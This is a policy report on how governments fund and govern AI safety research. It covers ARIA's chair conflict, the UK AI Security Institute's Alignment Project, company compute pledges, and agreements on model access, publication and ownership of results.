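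Ministers have few formal powers over ARIA's choices. Under the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, they can attach conditions to its funding, including repayment, and give it binding directions on national security grounds. ARIA must also supply them with information. The law firm Mills & Reeve explained in 2022 that the agency would be exempt from public procurement rules and the Freedom of Information Act. Three peers tabled amendments to remove both exemptions (House of Lords, *Amendments to be moved on report*), but Parliament kept the exemptions.

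The procurement exemption is easier to defend than secrecy, because formal tendering can take months and works best when the buyer can describe what it wants. *Freedom of Information, but only if no questions are asked*, by the political reform campaign group Unlock Democracy, pointed out that DARPA is subject to America's freedom of information law although it works on national security. Answering requests takes staff time, but DARPA's long record suggests that an agency can answer them and still take risks.

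In 2026 ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, accepted a senior job at Anthropic while intending to stay on at the agency. Officials learned of the plan on 31 July. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told Parliament in a letter that officials agreed in August that Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and that information obtained as chair would be safeguarded. The job became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the two roles a "clear conflict of interest" (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford resigned on 6 September, saying the Anthropic role should not distract from ARIA's work. Clifford agreed to remain until 6 November while the government began looking for a successor.

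For those two months the government banned new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic and required the agency to report every fortnight on how the safeguards were working. These measures were stricter than the August ones, and they show how hard such a conflict is to manage. Much of ARIA's research involves AI, so a chair who steps aside whenever Anthropic might benefit will miss many of the important decisions, and a ban on partnerships cuts the agency off from a leading developer. Onwurah asked whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by stepping aside. A paid job at an AI developer is probably too serious a conflict for the chair of a body that funds AI research. The case also suggests that publicity matters at least as much as internal rules, since officials had judged the arrangement acceptable before it became public.

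### Charities and intermediaries

Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years and gave CIFAR an independent research programme within it. CIFAR gets money from the governments of Canada, Alberta and Québec, as well as from foundations, companies and individuals. It already had experience with national AI programmes, so the government did not have to set up a new research funder. Distance from ministers also helps researchers publish unwelcome findings. But the government gives up some control, and citizens who dislike a decision cannot clearly attribute it to a minister.

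The arrangement also helps Canada take part in programmes abroad. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) reported that the Canadian institute would contribute up to $1 million to the Alignment Project through CIFAR, for Canadian research. Canada avoids the cost of a separate call, and its money still supports researchers at home. For a small country, this may be the best use of a modest budget if it is happy with the topics AISI has chosen.

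Renaissance Philanthropy has a narrower job, helping to administer OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project. AISI still chooses the projects, and OpenAI said its money would not "influence the existing process", Business Today reported. An intermediary can help a ministry that is unused to handling private donations, and it keeps the donor a step away from the people who make the awards. But its clients are donors, and a government that also let it choose the topics would be giving control of a public programme to an organisation that neither voters nor Parliament can hold to account.

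### Arrangements in other countries

The United States has placed its centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The centre, until recently called CAISI, had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its budget is still $10 million a year. Transformer reported that in April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job of director, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in.

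Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this will soften the centre's findings, while others hope that it will bring more influence and money. Transformer found that the centre had little part in decisions to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6, even though it appears to have tested Mythos days before the model went offline. The centre has expert staff, including Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, but no developer or federal agency has a legal duty to act on its findings.

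The European Union's AI Office, which opened in 2024, is part of the European Commission and helps enforce the EU's AI Act. It can require information from developers, whereas AISI has to ask for it. EU research grants come mainly from a separate programme, Horizon Europe, in which outside experts score proposals. The Commission therefore keeps regulation largely separate from the selection of research projects, although it is ultimately responsible for both.

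Singapore, Japan and South Korea set up their AI safety institutes within existing organisations. In 2024 Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre its institute. The government had founded the centre at Nanyang Technological University two years earlier with S$50 million. Japan set up its institute in February 2024 at the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body linked to the industry ministry. South Korea opened one that November at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. An institute can start quickly within an existing organisation because the host already has offices, a payroll and people who can sign contracts. However, the host may also influence the institute to serve its own interests, such as developing the national technology industry.

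### Surviving a change of government

Ministers can create or reorganise a unit quickly. Andy Burnham abolished DSIT when he became prime minister in July 2026. Responsibility for AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). ARIA came under a new business and science department. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Government, a think tank, that each new department costs at least £15 million at the outset and much more in lost productivity. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random.

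AISI was also changing its leadership. Its interim director returned to GCHQ, and in August UKTN (2026) reported the appointment of Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped to set up the institute. The move may yet benefit AISI, which now sits closer to the prime minister. AISI also kept its four-year budget after the department that granted it ceased to exist, and the Treasury then added to it.

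A planned AI bill would have given AISI more independence by making it an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund but do not run from day to day, according to *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* (Jackson, 2025). Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that no such bill had appeared by September 2026. American legislators have got further. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, to establish the American centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte also proposed raising the centre's funding to $100 million a year, but FedScoop reported that he withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew exactly what the centre would need.

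A law makes an institute harder to abolish but does not guarantee that it can do its job. The American centre kept its budget while the administration removed its director and stopped it from publishing. A useful law would protect publication and limit the grounds for dismissing a director. Several years of guaranteed money may matter more than the institute's legal status to the researchers it funds, since a university can hire someone for three years only if it expects to be able to pay them.

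Independence also has drawbacks. Researchers at an arm's-length body might lose some access to intelligence agencies, and ministers might pay less attention to their advice. The case for keeping testing inside government is fairly strong, because secrets and quick decisions matter in that work. Basic research grants need neither, and would be safer with a research council or a charity.

### Testing companies and raising money from them

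The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the models of companies that also support its grant fund, the Alignment Project. The institute lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the fund's backers, and Anthropic was part of the original coalition. Even if no donor made a threat, an institute that hopes for another donation might hesitate to publish a damaging result, or might prefer research topics that its donors like.

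The companies' funding gives them limited leverage over AISI. OpenAI's £5.6 million equals about 8% of AISI's annual budget and goes to outside researchers rather than AISI salaries, so AISI could lose all of it without having to cut any testers.

Access to models is a bigger weakness. AISI gets models before release under voluntary agreements, so a developer can stop cooperating without breaking any law. In September 2026 there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). AISI confirmed that month that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models,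 including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. AISI would depend on the companies for access even if it took no money from them, but donations give it another reason to keep them happy.

Little so far suggests that this has made AISI lenient. It has found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which is encouraging, but companies have good reason to publicise flaws they have already fixed. A better test would be how AISI handles a serious finding that a developer wants to keep quiet.

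The safest solution would be for another organisation to take the companies' money and choose the winners, with AISI advising on topics. Britain has already tried part of this, since UKRI and the Alan Turing Institute helped to deliver AISI's 2024 grants on protecting society. But a separate panel would know less about the newest models and would probably take longer. If the government decides AISI's expertise is worth the risk, it should at least keep the testers out of fundraising and ask companies to commit their money several years in advance, so that no donation is up for renewal while AISI is testing the donor's model.

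## Combining public money with company cash, computing power and model access

A joint fund lets researchers apply once to several backers. The Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with over £15 million from the AI Security Institute (AISI), other public bodies, foundations and companies, and the government invited others to contribute research grants, computing power or investment in start-ups. By February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute and several smaller backers had joined, and the total had risen by £12 million to £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI's £5.6 million was nearly half of the increase and about 21% of the new total. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced no figure for Microsoft's contribution.

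About 60 projects shared the money, an average of £450,000 each. At that average, OpenAI's contribution paid for about 12 of them.

### One fund, several sets of rules

Different parts of the £27 million are open to different applicants. Canada's contribution of up to $1 million, reserved for Canadian research, helped to pay for four projects, each receiving up to $165,000 a year, according to Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. At that maximum rate, $1 million would last the four projects about 18 months. Amazon Web Services provided up to £5 million in cloud credits on top of the original £15 million, according to Davidson. Private investors offered companies venture capital in return for shares. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explained that universities and non-profits would typically receive grants instead,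 and that only certain funders would consider for-profit companies.

The source of the money can also affect how long a project lasts. The AI Security Institute (AISI) recommended four to six months for projects that it funded directly, and six to 24 months for the fund in general. The shorter period probably reflects the British government's financial year, which ends in March, about four months after the first awards were due. Few universities can recruit a good researcher for a five-month post. Partners' money can pay for two-year projects, so it is worth more to some applicants than the same amount from AISI.

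In return for these complications, researchers fill in one form and the backers share the cost of reviewing more than 800 applications.

A joint fund provides less continuity. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute promised a second round that summer. It later announced on the fund's website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

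### A laboratory with twice as much credit as cash

The AI Biosecurity Lab relies much more on companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to twice the government's £100 million, but *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) points out that none of their share is cash. OpenAI is giving £100 million in credits for using its computers and models, plus "trusted access" to its most capable relevant models through a programme called Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic's "up to £100 million" includes technical support, so part of that sum may pay for its own staff's time.

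Two other companies offered support with no stated monetary value. Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will provide its models and expertise. The Cabinet Office says Google DeepMind will "look to provide" access to its models, which is weaker than a commitment.

Credits cannot pay for salaries, rent or laboratory experiments. If the lab spent all its money and credits evenly over five years, and each researcher cost £200,000 a year including overheads and laboratory work, the public money would employ 100 researchers. Each would have £400,000 of credits a year, twice what it costs to employ them. They might be able to use that much, because AI agents can run many analyses at once. But a lab that received the whole £300 million in cash would probably hire more people and buy fewer credits.

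The government also hopes to attract philanthropic money, which would improve the balance. Stan notes that the government has not named a director, site or start date, or said how long the £100 million should last.

### Nvidia's pledge

Ten days before the government announced the lab, the chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing power worth $250 million over five years to British safety research, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. That is $50 million a year, or about £37 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its grant, which is more than half of AISI's annual funding.

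Nvidia said in its announcement that most of the computing power will go to the wider British safety and security research community. The rest will support Imperial College London and two laboratories, one led by the University of Oxford and the other by University College London. Nvidia will pay British cloud companies in its partner programme to provide the computing power, rather than run the computers itself. It has yet to agree which companies will take part, how the system will work and what the commercial terms will be.

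The pledge could ease the universities' shortage of computing power, but researchers can use it only to study the safety and security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A government that received £37 million a year in cash could decide each year what most needed studying.

### What credits are worth

A company normally describes its credits by what a customer would pay for them. That can differ a good deal from what they cost the company, and from what they are worth to researchers. Suppose a company adds £10 million of credits to a fund that has £5 million of public money. The following assumptions are invented:

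- The credits are worth £10 million at list price, and researchers use all of them.
- Supplying them costs the company 40% of the list price.
- Without the gift, the researchers would have spent £3 million of their own money on the same service.
- They would not have paid full price for the other £7 million of use, which is worth 30p in the pound to them.

| Way of valuing the credits | Calculation | Value | Company's share of the joint fund |
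|---|---|---|---|
| List price | As advertised | £10 million | 67% |
| Company's cost of supply | 40% of £10 million | £4 million | 44% |
| Purchases the researchers avoid | As assumed | £3 million | 38% |
| Avoided purchases plus the value of extra use | £3 million + 30% of £7 million | £5.1 million | 50% |

The public funder should care most about the last two rows. The £3 million is cash that researchers can now spend on something else, and the £5.1 million is their total benefit. The cost of supply is a better measure of the company's generosity. The list price is useful for estimating how many experiments the credits will buy, but it overstates the company's contribution. If the company received votes in proportion to its advertised share, it would have two thirds of them while providing half or less of the value.

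Unused credits widen the gap between the advertised value of a contribution and both its cost to the company and its benefit to researchers. If a quarter of the credits expire, the company can still advertise £10 million, but its cost falls to £3 million. The benefit to researchers falls to £4.35 million if they skip the least valuable uses.

The cost of supply is the hardest of these figures for an outsider to estimate, because it depends on how busy the company's computers are. If the chips would otherwise be idle, the gift costs little more than the electricity, perhaps £1 million in this example. If customers are waiting for capacity, the company gives up sales and the cost could approach £10 million. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and states that demand has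 historically exceeded capacity. This suggests that Anthropic's credits cost it considerably more than the electricity.

Gan's paper is about how a developer should find computing power for its own safety research, but the reasoning also applies to gifts of computing power. If the developer's computers are already fully used, the computing power it gives away has to come from customers or from research on more capable models. Taking it from that research slightly slows the developer's progress.

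The AI Security Institute (AISI) has stricter rules on in-kind contributions for the researchers it funds than the government applies to its headline funding figures. AISI's *Alignment Project Cost Guidance* lets a university claim the cost of cloud computing but not contributions in kind. If a collaborator supplies materials or minor equipment, the university must list them at cost. The government could apply the same rule to company pledges by publishing the cost of supply next to the list price. If companies object that this would reveal their profit margins, an independent accountant could confirm a range for the cost.

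Long pledges are also hard to value because computing gets cheaper. Suppose its price falls by 30% a year. If Nvidia spends $50 million each year at that year's prices, researchers will get about four times as much computing power in the fifth year as in the first. If Nvidia instead promises a fixed amount of computing power each year and values all of it at today's prices, buying the same five years of service year by year would cost only about $139 million. Either arrangement could be described as "valued at $250 million", so it is worth specifying which one is meant before anyone signs.

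Cheaper computing is a reason to spend later, but delaying safety research also delays its benefits. In Gan's model, a developer that diverts computing power from customers to safety research should generally divert a larger share at the start, because early knowledge reduces danger for longer. The model relies on assumed risks and describes a single developer, so it doesn't establish how Nvidia should spread its pledge over time, but it does give a reason to question an even split.

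Model access doesn't fit the table. A biosecurity researcher, for example, may need a model that will discuss dangerous pathogens in detail, which developers generally prevent their public models from doing. The researcher can't buy that access, so donating it saves no money, but the project may be impossible without it. Rather than value access in pounds, a funder would do better to describe which models are included, how many researchers can use them, for how long, and whether the researchers can examine the models' internal workings or only their answers.

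### How a donor could influence the research

The most obvious worry is that a company will help to choose the projects. OpenAI has denied that its grant influences the selection, and added in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that the money pays for more of the projects that reviewers have already vetted. The dates support this for the first round, since AISI had scheduled the selection for three months before OpenAI announced its grant.

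But the fund's rules allow donors to assess applications. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* told applicants that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. OpenAI's statement is compatible with this, since a company can choose not to use that right, but the statement covers only OpenAI. Anthropic and AWS were backers from the beginning and could have scored applications in the first round. Outsiders can't tell whether they did without seeing the scores.

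Some backers need their own criteria. Canada has to check that a project is Canadian, and an investor has to judge whether a start-up can make money. But it is risky to let a company that sells AI models score the scientific merit of research that might show those models to be unsafe. AISI could easily forbid this while still letting backers apply criteria such as nationality and commercial potential.

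AISI also promised that an independent panel would review full applications. In the guidance, "independent" means independent of the AISI researchers who helped applicants improve their proposals. This prevents those researchers from assessing work they advised on, but it doesn't require the panel to be independent of donors.

Companies can also influence a fund through its advisers. The Alignment Project's advisers guide its "direction and research focus", according to the AI Security Institute. One of them is Zico Kolter, whom the official lists describe as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Transformer also identified him as a member of OpenAI's board. The government didn't mention his board role when it launched the fund or when it announced in February 2026 that OpenAI was giving £5.6 million. The second omission mattered more because OpenAI was now contributing money. The government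 did disclose that another adviser, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind.

Conflicts of interest can also arise when no company is involved. One of the first grants went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who also advises the fund. Neither Bengio's position nor Kolter's is evidence of favouritism, and AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage. Because such ties are common in a small field, it is more important to publish them, along with the decisions each adviser stayed out of.

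The choice of topics may matter more than the choice of projects, because a donor can steer a field through the topics it funds without rejecting any applications. Nvidia, for example, openly restricts its pledge to AI agents. Research on hardware for inspecting data centres would probably fall outside the pledge, although it concerns Nvidia's own products and could help governments enforce limits on AI. Nvidia also expects the programme to include research that uses its own software for running agents securely. This work could be useful to everyone, and Nvidia says the findings should inform safeguards across the industry, but it could also make Nvidia's software the standard choice.

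OpenAI says that developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, and that outsiders can contribute conceptual, theoretical and exploratory work. This division of labour suits OpenAI quite well. There is a good case for paying outsiders to do theory, especially if today's methods stop working. But outsiders find it hard to study the newest models partly because developers control access to them. If every fund accepted this division, outsiders would do little research on those models, even though they are best placed to criticise them.

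Credits can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. A team with free access to one company's models will tend to study those models and build tools around them. When the credits run out, the team has to pay that company or rebuild its work. The AI Biosecurity Lab is especially exposed to this risk because it plans to build systems that public health bodies will use.

### Evidence from industry-funded papers

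Evidence on whether company money changes AI safety research is thin. The closest recent study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch, 2025), covers AI research in general. It compared papers funded by large technology companies with papers that had no such funding. Papers at leading AI conferences cited the industry-funded papers more often. The industry-funded papers increasingly cited other industry-funded work and relied more on recent publications.

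This pattern could arise because companies draw researchers towards their own interests, or because they fund people who already work on large, recent models, for which most of the relevant papers are new and come from industry. It is also impossible to tell from citations whether a researcher dropped an awkward question or softened a conclusion. The trends support little more than Gnewuch's statement that they "raise questions" about control over research topics.

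If industry-funded AI safety papers mostly cite each other, researchers could overlook ideas that no company has a reason to fund. To reduce that risk, a public funder might reserve some of its own money for work that uses no company's models.

The Alignment Project's first awards are mildly reassuring because its backers evidently did not insist on research that improves their current products. One grant went to LawZero, which is trying to build an AI system very different from the agents that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Its parts explain their reasoning to each other in ordinary language, and one of them is trained to act as little as possible on its own initiative. Another grant went to economists who study how to design rules and incentives for AI systems, and a third to physicists looking for ways to make training more predictable. However, AISI picked these three examples to advertise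 the fund, and a fair test would look at all 60 projects.

A researcher could easily begin such a test by counting how many projects in the published list of awards critically examine a donor's models, then doing the same for a fund without company money. AISI could go further and compare what grantees later publish, grouped by who funded them. With 60 projects, the comparison would detect only a large effect, and the backers may have chosen different kinds of project to begin with.

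### Why governments take the money anyway

One defence of company contributions is that pooling them dilutes each donor's influence. This holds fairly well for the Alignment Project's cash, because without OpenAI the fund would still have had more than £21 million, enough for about 48 projects of average size. The defence is much weaker for the AI Biosecurity Lab, where two companies provide up to two thirds of the advertised total and also control the models the lab will depend on. It doesn't apply to Nvidia's programme, which has only one donor.

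Independent panels help limit donors' influence over which applications are funded, if donors cannot overrule them or score applications separately. They do less to limit influence over research topics, because a panel can choose only from the applications it receives, and researchers write those to fit the call. Disclosure is easier and lets outsiders judge conflicts of interest for themselves, but it does not remove them. It may also lead readers to trust an adviser too much because the adviser has been open about a company role.

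The best reason to accept company help is that some research cannot happen without it. A government could replace £5.6 million in cash, but no amount of public money will let a university examine the inside of a model that its developer keeps private. This argument covers less than companies sometimes suggest, because only access that is not for sale justifies giving a company special treatment. The Alignment Project, for example, offers credits for using models through their developers' ordinary interfaces, which anyone with enough money can usually buy.

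These differences suggest that funding rules should depend on the type of research. Mathematicians working on alignment theory mostly need salaries, and a company that contributes cash to a pooled fund has little influence over them. Teams that experiment on models can accept credits, preferably from several companies. When researchers test a donor's own products, the company has to provide access, but public money should pay the researchers.

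### Safeguards that outsiders can check

A joint fund's promise of independence is more convincing if outsiders can test it. The table lists safeguards for such a fund and shows how well the three British cases meet them.

| Safeguard | How an outsider could check it | Position in the British cases |
|---|---|---|
| The funder publishes each contribution, separates cash from credits, and states the price and period used | Add up the contributions and compare them with the advertised total, then compare pledges with deliveries each year | OpenAI's grant and the limit on AWS's credits are public. The government announced no figure for Microsoft and no period for the AI Biosecurity Lab's credits. |
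| Companies do not score scientific merit | Read the selection rules, look up the panel members, and request the scoring records | The AI Security Institute's guidance lets every funder score applications. |
| The funder sets its research priorities before companies join and dates any changes | Compare the versions from before and after each donation | The Alignment Project had priorities before OpenAI joined, but Anthropic and AWS were already backers. |
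| Advisers declare company roles and stay out of related decisions | Compare official biographies with company boards and the list of awards | The government's lists omit Kolter's seat on OpenAI's board. |
| Researchers can choose between several companies' models and computers | Ask grantees whether they could switch, and count which models appear in their papers | The Alignment Project has computing from AWS and other providers. Nvidia has not yet chosen its cloud partners. |
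| Companies commit for several years and cannot withdraw because of a critical finding | Read the termination clauses, and see whether support continues after a critical paper | Nvidia has promised five years, but the terms are not final. |

Some of these checks depend on the Freedom of Information Act, which covers AISI because it is part of a government department, although AISI can refuse requests on grounds such as national security. The Act applies to listed public bodies and to companies that the public sector wholly owns, so the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will be an independent non-profit, could fall outside it while spending £100 million of public money. The government can still make openness a condition of its funding. It has also yet to appoint the lab's scientific advisory committee, which will include people from industry, and could publish their financial interests when it names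 them.

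## Agreeing on access, publication and ownership

Governments and AI developers often work together without paying each other. A developer might let government researchers test a model before release, or assign some of its scientists to a joint paper. The partners still have to agree on who can see what, who can publish, and who owns the results. Some agreements are statements of intent that either side can drop, while others are contracts that a court can enforce.

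### Britain's memoranda with Google DeepMind

A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do, usually without creating legal duties. Britain and Google DeepMind announced two on 11 December 2025. The wider one, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), covers public services and science as well as AI security. Google DeepMind promises AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models", and both sides promise to exchange technical information and do joint research. The memorandum runs for 36 months, until about December 2028, but it is voluntary and not legally binding, so either side could stop cooperating without penalty. It also commits neither side to any spending.

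The other memorandum, between AISI and Google DeepMind, focuses on foundational security and safety research, according to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). In *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, AISI promises shared access to data and ideas, joint publications and dedicated work between the two teams. The teams are starting with AI's effects on the economy and ways to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. AISI's announcement does not explain who decides when the partners disagree about a joint paper. AISI still featured the partnership on its home page in October 2026.

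A binding agreement would give AISI more certainty, but Google would probably promise less in it. Few company lawyers would approve a guarantee of access to a model that does not exist yet and may turn out to be dangerous or commercially sensitive.

Another government can also interrupt access. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers because it wanted to secure American systems first. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but missed Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A contract might not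 have protected AISI's access, because an American company would find it hard to refuse its own government in favour of a British one.

### American testing agreements

The American centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first memoranda in 2024. These gave it access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models before and after launch, according to ExecutiveGov's *US AI Safety Institute Inks Research & Testing Agreements With OpenAI, Anthropic*. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and announced that it had renegotiated the earlier ones to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

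Developers provide models and information, and the government gives them feedback from national security specialists. Participation is voluntary, and NIST mentions no penalty for withdrawing. All five major American developers now take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. This suggests that they see some benefit in participating, or at least some risk in staying out.

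The government can change its side of the arrangement too. The centre has stopped publishing its assessments, and in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A developer that agreed to share models with a technical agency may now wonder who else will see the results.

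President Trump created another route in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency sets a classified standard for AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and decides which models meet it. Participating developers are expected to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", which include companies that run critical infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the government can catch mistakes when one official both writes the standard and applies it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, check the assessments. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS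 News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Cooperative research agreements and the NIST consortium

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a contract between an American federal laboratory and an outside partner. Both can contribute staff, equipment and intellectual property. The partner can also contribute money, but the laboratory cannot pay the partner. U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 3710a* (2011) allows federal laboratories to sign CRADAs with companies, universities, foundations and state governments, among others. It also sets some of the terms in advance, so a CRADA depends less on goodwill than a memorandum does.

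NIST uses CRADAs to run a consortium on AI measurement. It announced the consortium in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 280 member organisations. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and widened its purpose to include innovation, adoption and the promotion of American AI. Some of the safety work continues. One of the six task groups deals with chemical and biological security, and another looks for gaps in the science of evaluation. According to its *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST expected activities to resume "in earnest" in August 2026.

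Consortium members contribute expertise, products, data or models, and in return help to shape tests and draft standards that the whole industry may later use. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting changes to the consortium. A university that joined in 2024 to work on safety had a binding contract, but it did not hold the consortium to its original purpose. Partners who care about the purpose of a joint programme should write it into the agreement, along with a right to leave with their data if the purpose changes.

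### Access to unreleased models

Most outside researchers use a model through the same interface as customers. This requires little of the developer, but the model's safeguards may block the requests that researchers need to test. Under the American agreements, developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which let researchers see what a model could do for someone who bypassed them. Access to a model's internal workings would reveal more, perhaps including why it behaves as it does. It also creates the greatest risk of theft, so a developer may insist that researchers work on its premises or computers.

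The British memorandum promises "priority" access without defining it, so Google DeepMind could arguably keep its promise by providing a model either two months or two days before release. Vague wording suits a developer that doesn't yet know its release dates. A funder paying a team to test the model needs firmer terms, such as access to the version the company intends to sell, with and without safeguards, at least 30 days before release. If the company changes the model substantially after the tests, the team should get the new version too.

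### Confidentiality and publication

Developers have good reason to want some confidentiality, because a team with early access may learn how a company trains its models or when it plans to release them. The broadest confidentiality clause covers everything the team learns unless the company agrees otherwise, which can prevent the team from publishing its own results. A narrower clause covers only information the company has marked confidential, and leaves the team free to use anything it discovers for itself.

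Under American law, the government must not disclose trade secrets that it obtains from a partner in a CRADA. It can also keep some results of the joint work confidential for up to five years, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §3710a*. That may be reasonable for a new material or drug, but it is a very long time in AI, given that ChatGPT only appeared in November 2022.

Agreements can restrict researchers' right to publish to different degrees. The weakest restriction lets the partner company read a draft and comment. A stronger one lets it delay publication for a fixed period, usually to remove confidential details, file a patent or fix a fault. The strongest lets it block publication. A veto benefits the company most, but readers have little reason to trust a favourable study that the company could have blocked. Researchers benefit most from a right to publish after a short review, as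 does a funder that wants an independent check on the company.

AISI has favoured publication in its own work with universities. Its *Academic Engagement*, which dates from its time as the AI Safety Institute, promises that the results of joint projects "will be shared in the public domain", for example through papers written with AISI's researchers. But it doesn't set a deadline or explain what happens if a third party, such as the developer of the model under study, objects.

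NIST controls its consortium's publicity much more tightly. Members may describe their participation only in a paragraph that NIST has written, and must send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. They can repost news about the consortium on social media only if it comes from NIST. Some control is sensible, because a company could otherwise advertise its membership as a government endorsement of its products. But NIST could prevent this by banning claims of endorsement. The broader rules also make it harder for members to explain publicly why they think the consortium is going wrong.

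### Dangerous findings

Publishing some results could cause harm, even when both partners want to publish them. For example, if researchers find a way to make a model give detailed help with a biological weapon, they could publish everything, publish the conclusion without the method, or give the method only to the government and to developers whose models have the same weakness. Full publication lets other scientists check the work but also helps attackers. Publishing only the conclusion usually gives the public most of what it needs, since people can act on the news that a safeguard fails without knowing how to defeat it.

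The American agreements allow testing in classified settings, where government specialists can use secret information about real threats. This is valuable to the government and may be the only way to test some risks properly. But it suits universities badly, because doctoral students cannot put classified results in a thesis and foreign colleagues usually cannot see them. NIST plans to keep any national security research in separate groups, which members can join only at NIST's discretion, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*.

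The agreement also has to name someone to decide which results are dangerous. A company may be tempted to call a merely embarrassing result dangerous, and researchers who want a striking paper may take the risk too lightly. An expert whom both sides trust could decide within a fixed period, say 14 days, because without a deadline a temporary restriction can easily become permanent.

### Inventions and code

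Ownership matters most for results that somebody could sell, such as a detector for hidden behaviour in AI models. Often the inventor's employer owns the invention and gives the other partners a free licence to use it in research. This suits universities, which can then license the detector widely. A company that provided the model may prefer to own the invention or hold an exclusive licence, so that it could keep the detector from its competitors. That would be a poor outcome for a public funder, which wants every developer to use a good safety tool.

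Joint ownership can cause trouble when one owner wants to license a patent. In Britain, a co-owner needs the other owner's consent to do so, unless they have agreed otherwise. A company could therefore stop a university from licensing their jointly owned detector to one of the company's rivals. In the United States, each owner can generally grant licences without asking the other, so the same contract wording can have opposite effects in the two countries.

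Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 3710a*, a federal laboratory can give its partner an exclusive licence to an invention, but the government keeps the right to make the partner license it to a responsible applicant on reasonable terms. If the partner refuses, the government can grant the licence itself. It can use this power only in exceptional cases, such as when the partner is not meeting health or safety needs. A developer could therefore profit from the detector but would risk losing its exclusive rights if it kept an important safety tool from everyone else. A British funder could write a similar power into its agreements and make it easier to use.

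Copyright protects most code, so the partners also have to choose a software licence. AISI lists open-source code and public datasets among the ways its academic projects can share results. Open release helps other researchers check a finding and build on it, and it helps smaller developers that cannot afford to write their own tests. However, attackers can also use a published program that automatically searches for weaknesses, and developers may train their models on published test questions, deliberately or by accident. The models would then score better without being safer. A good compromise for a test is often to publish the code that runs it and keep some questions private.

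### Security checks on staff and institutions

A developer that shares an unreleased model wants to know who will use it. It could check only the institution, check every researcher, or require government security clearance. Checking only the institution is quick and lets a university manage its own staff, but the developer must then rely on the university's judgement. Clearance provides more protection, but it adds months of delay and excludes many foreign researchers.

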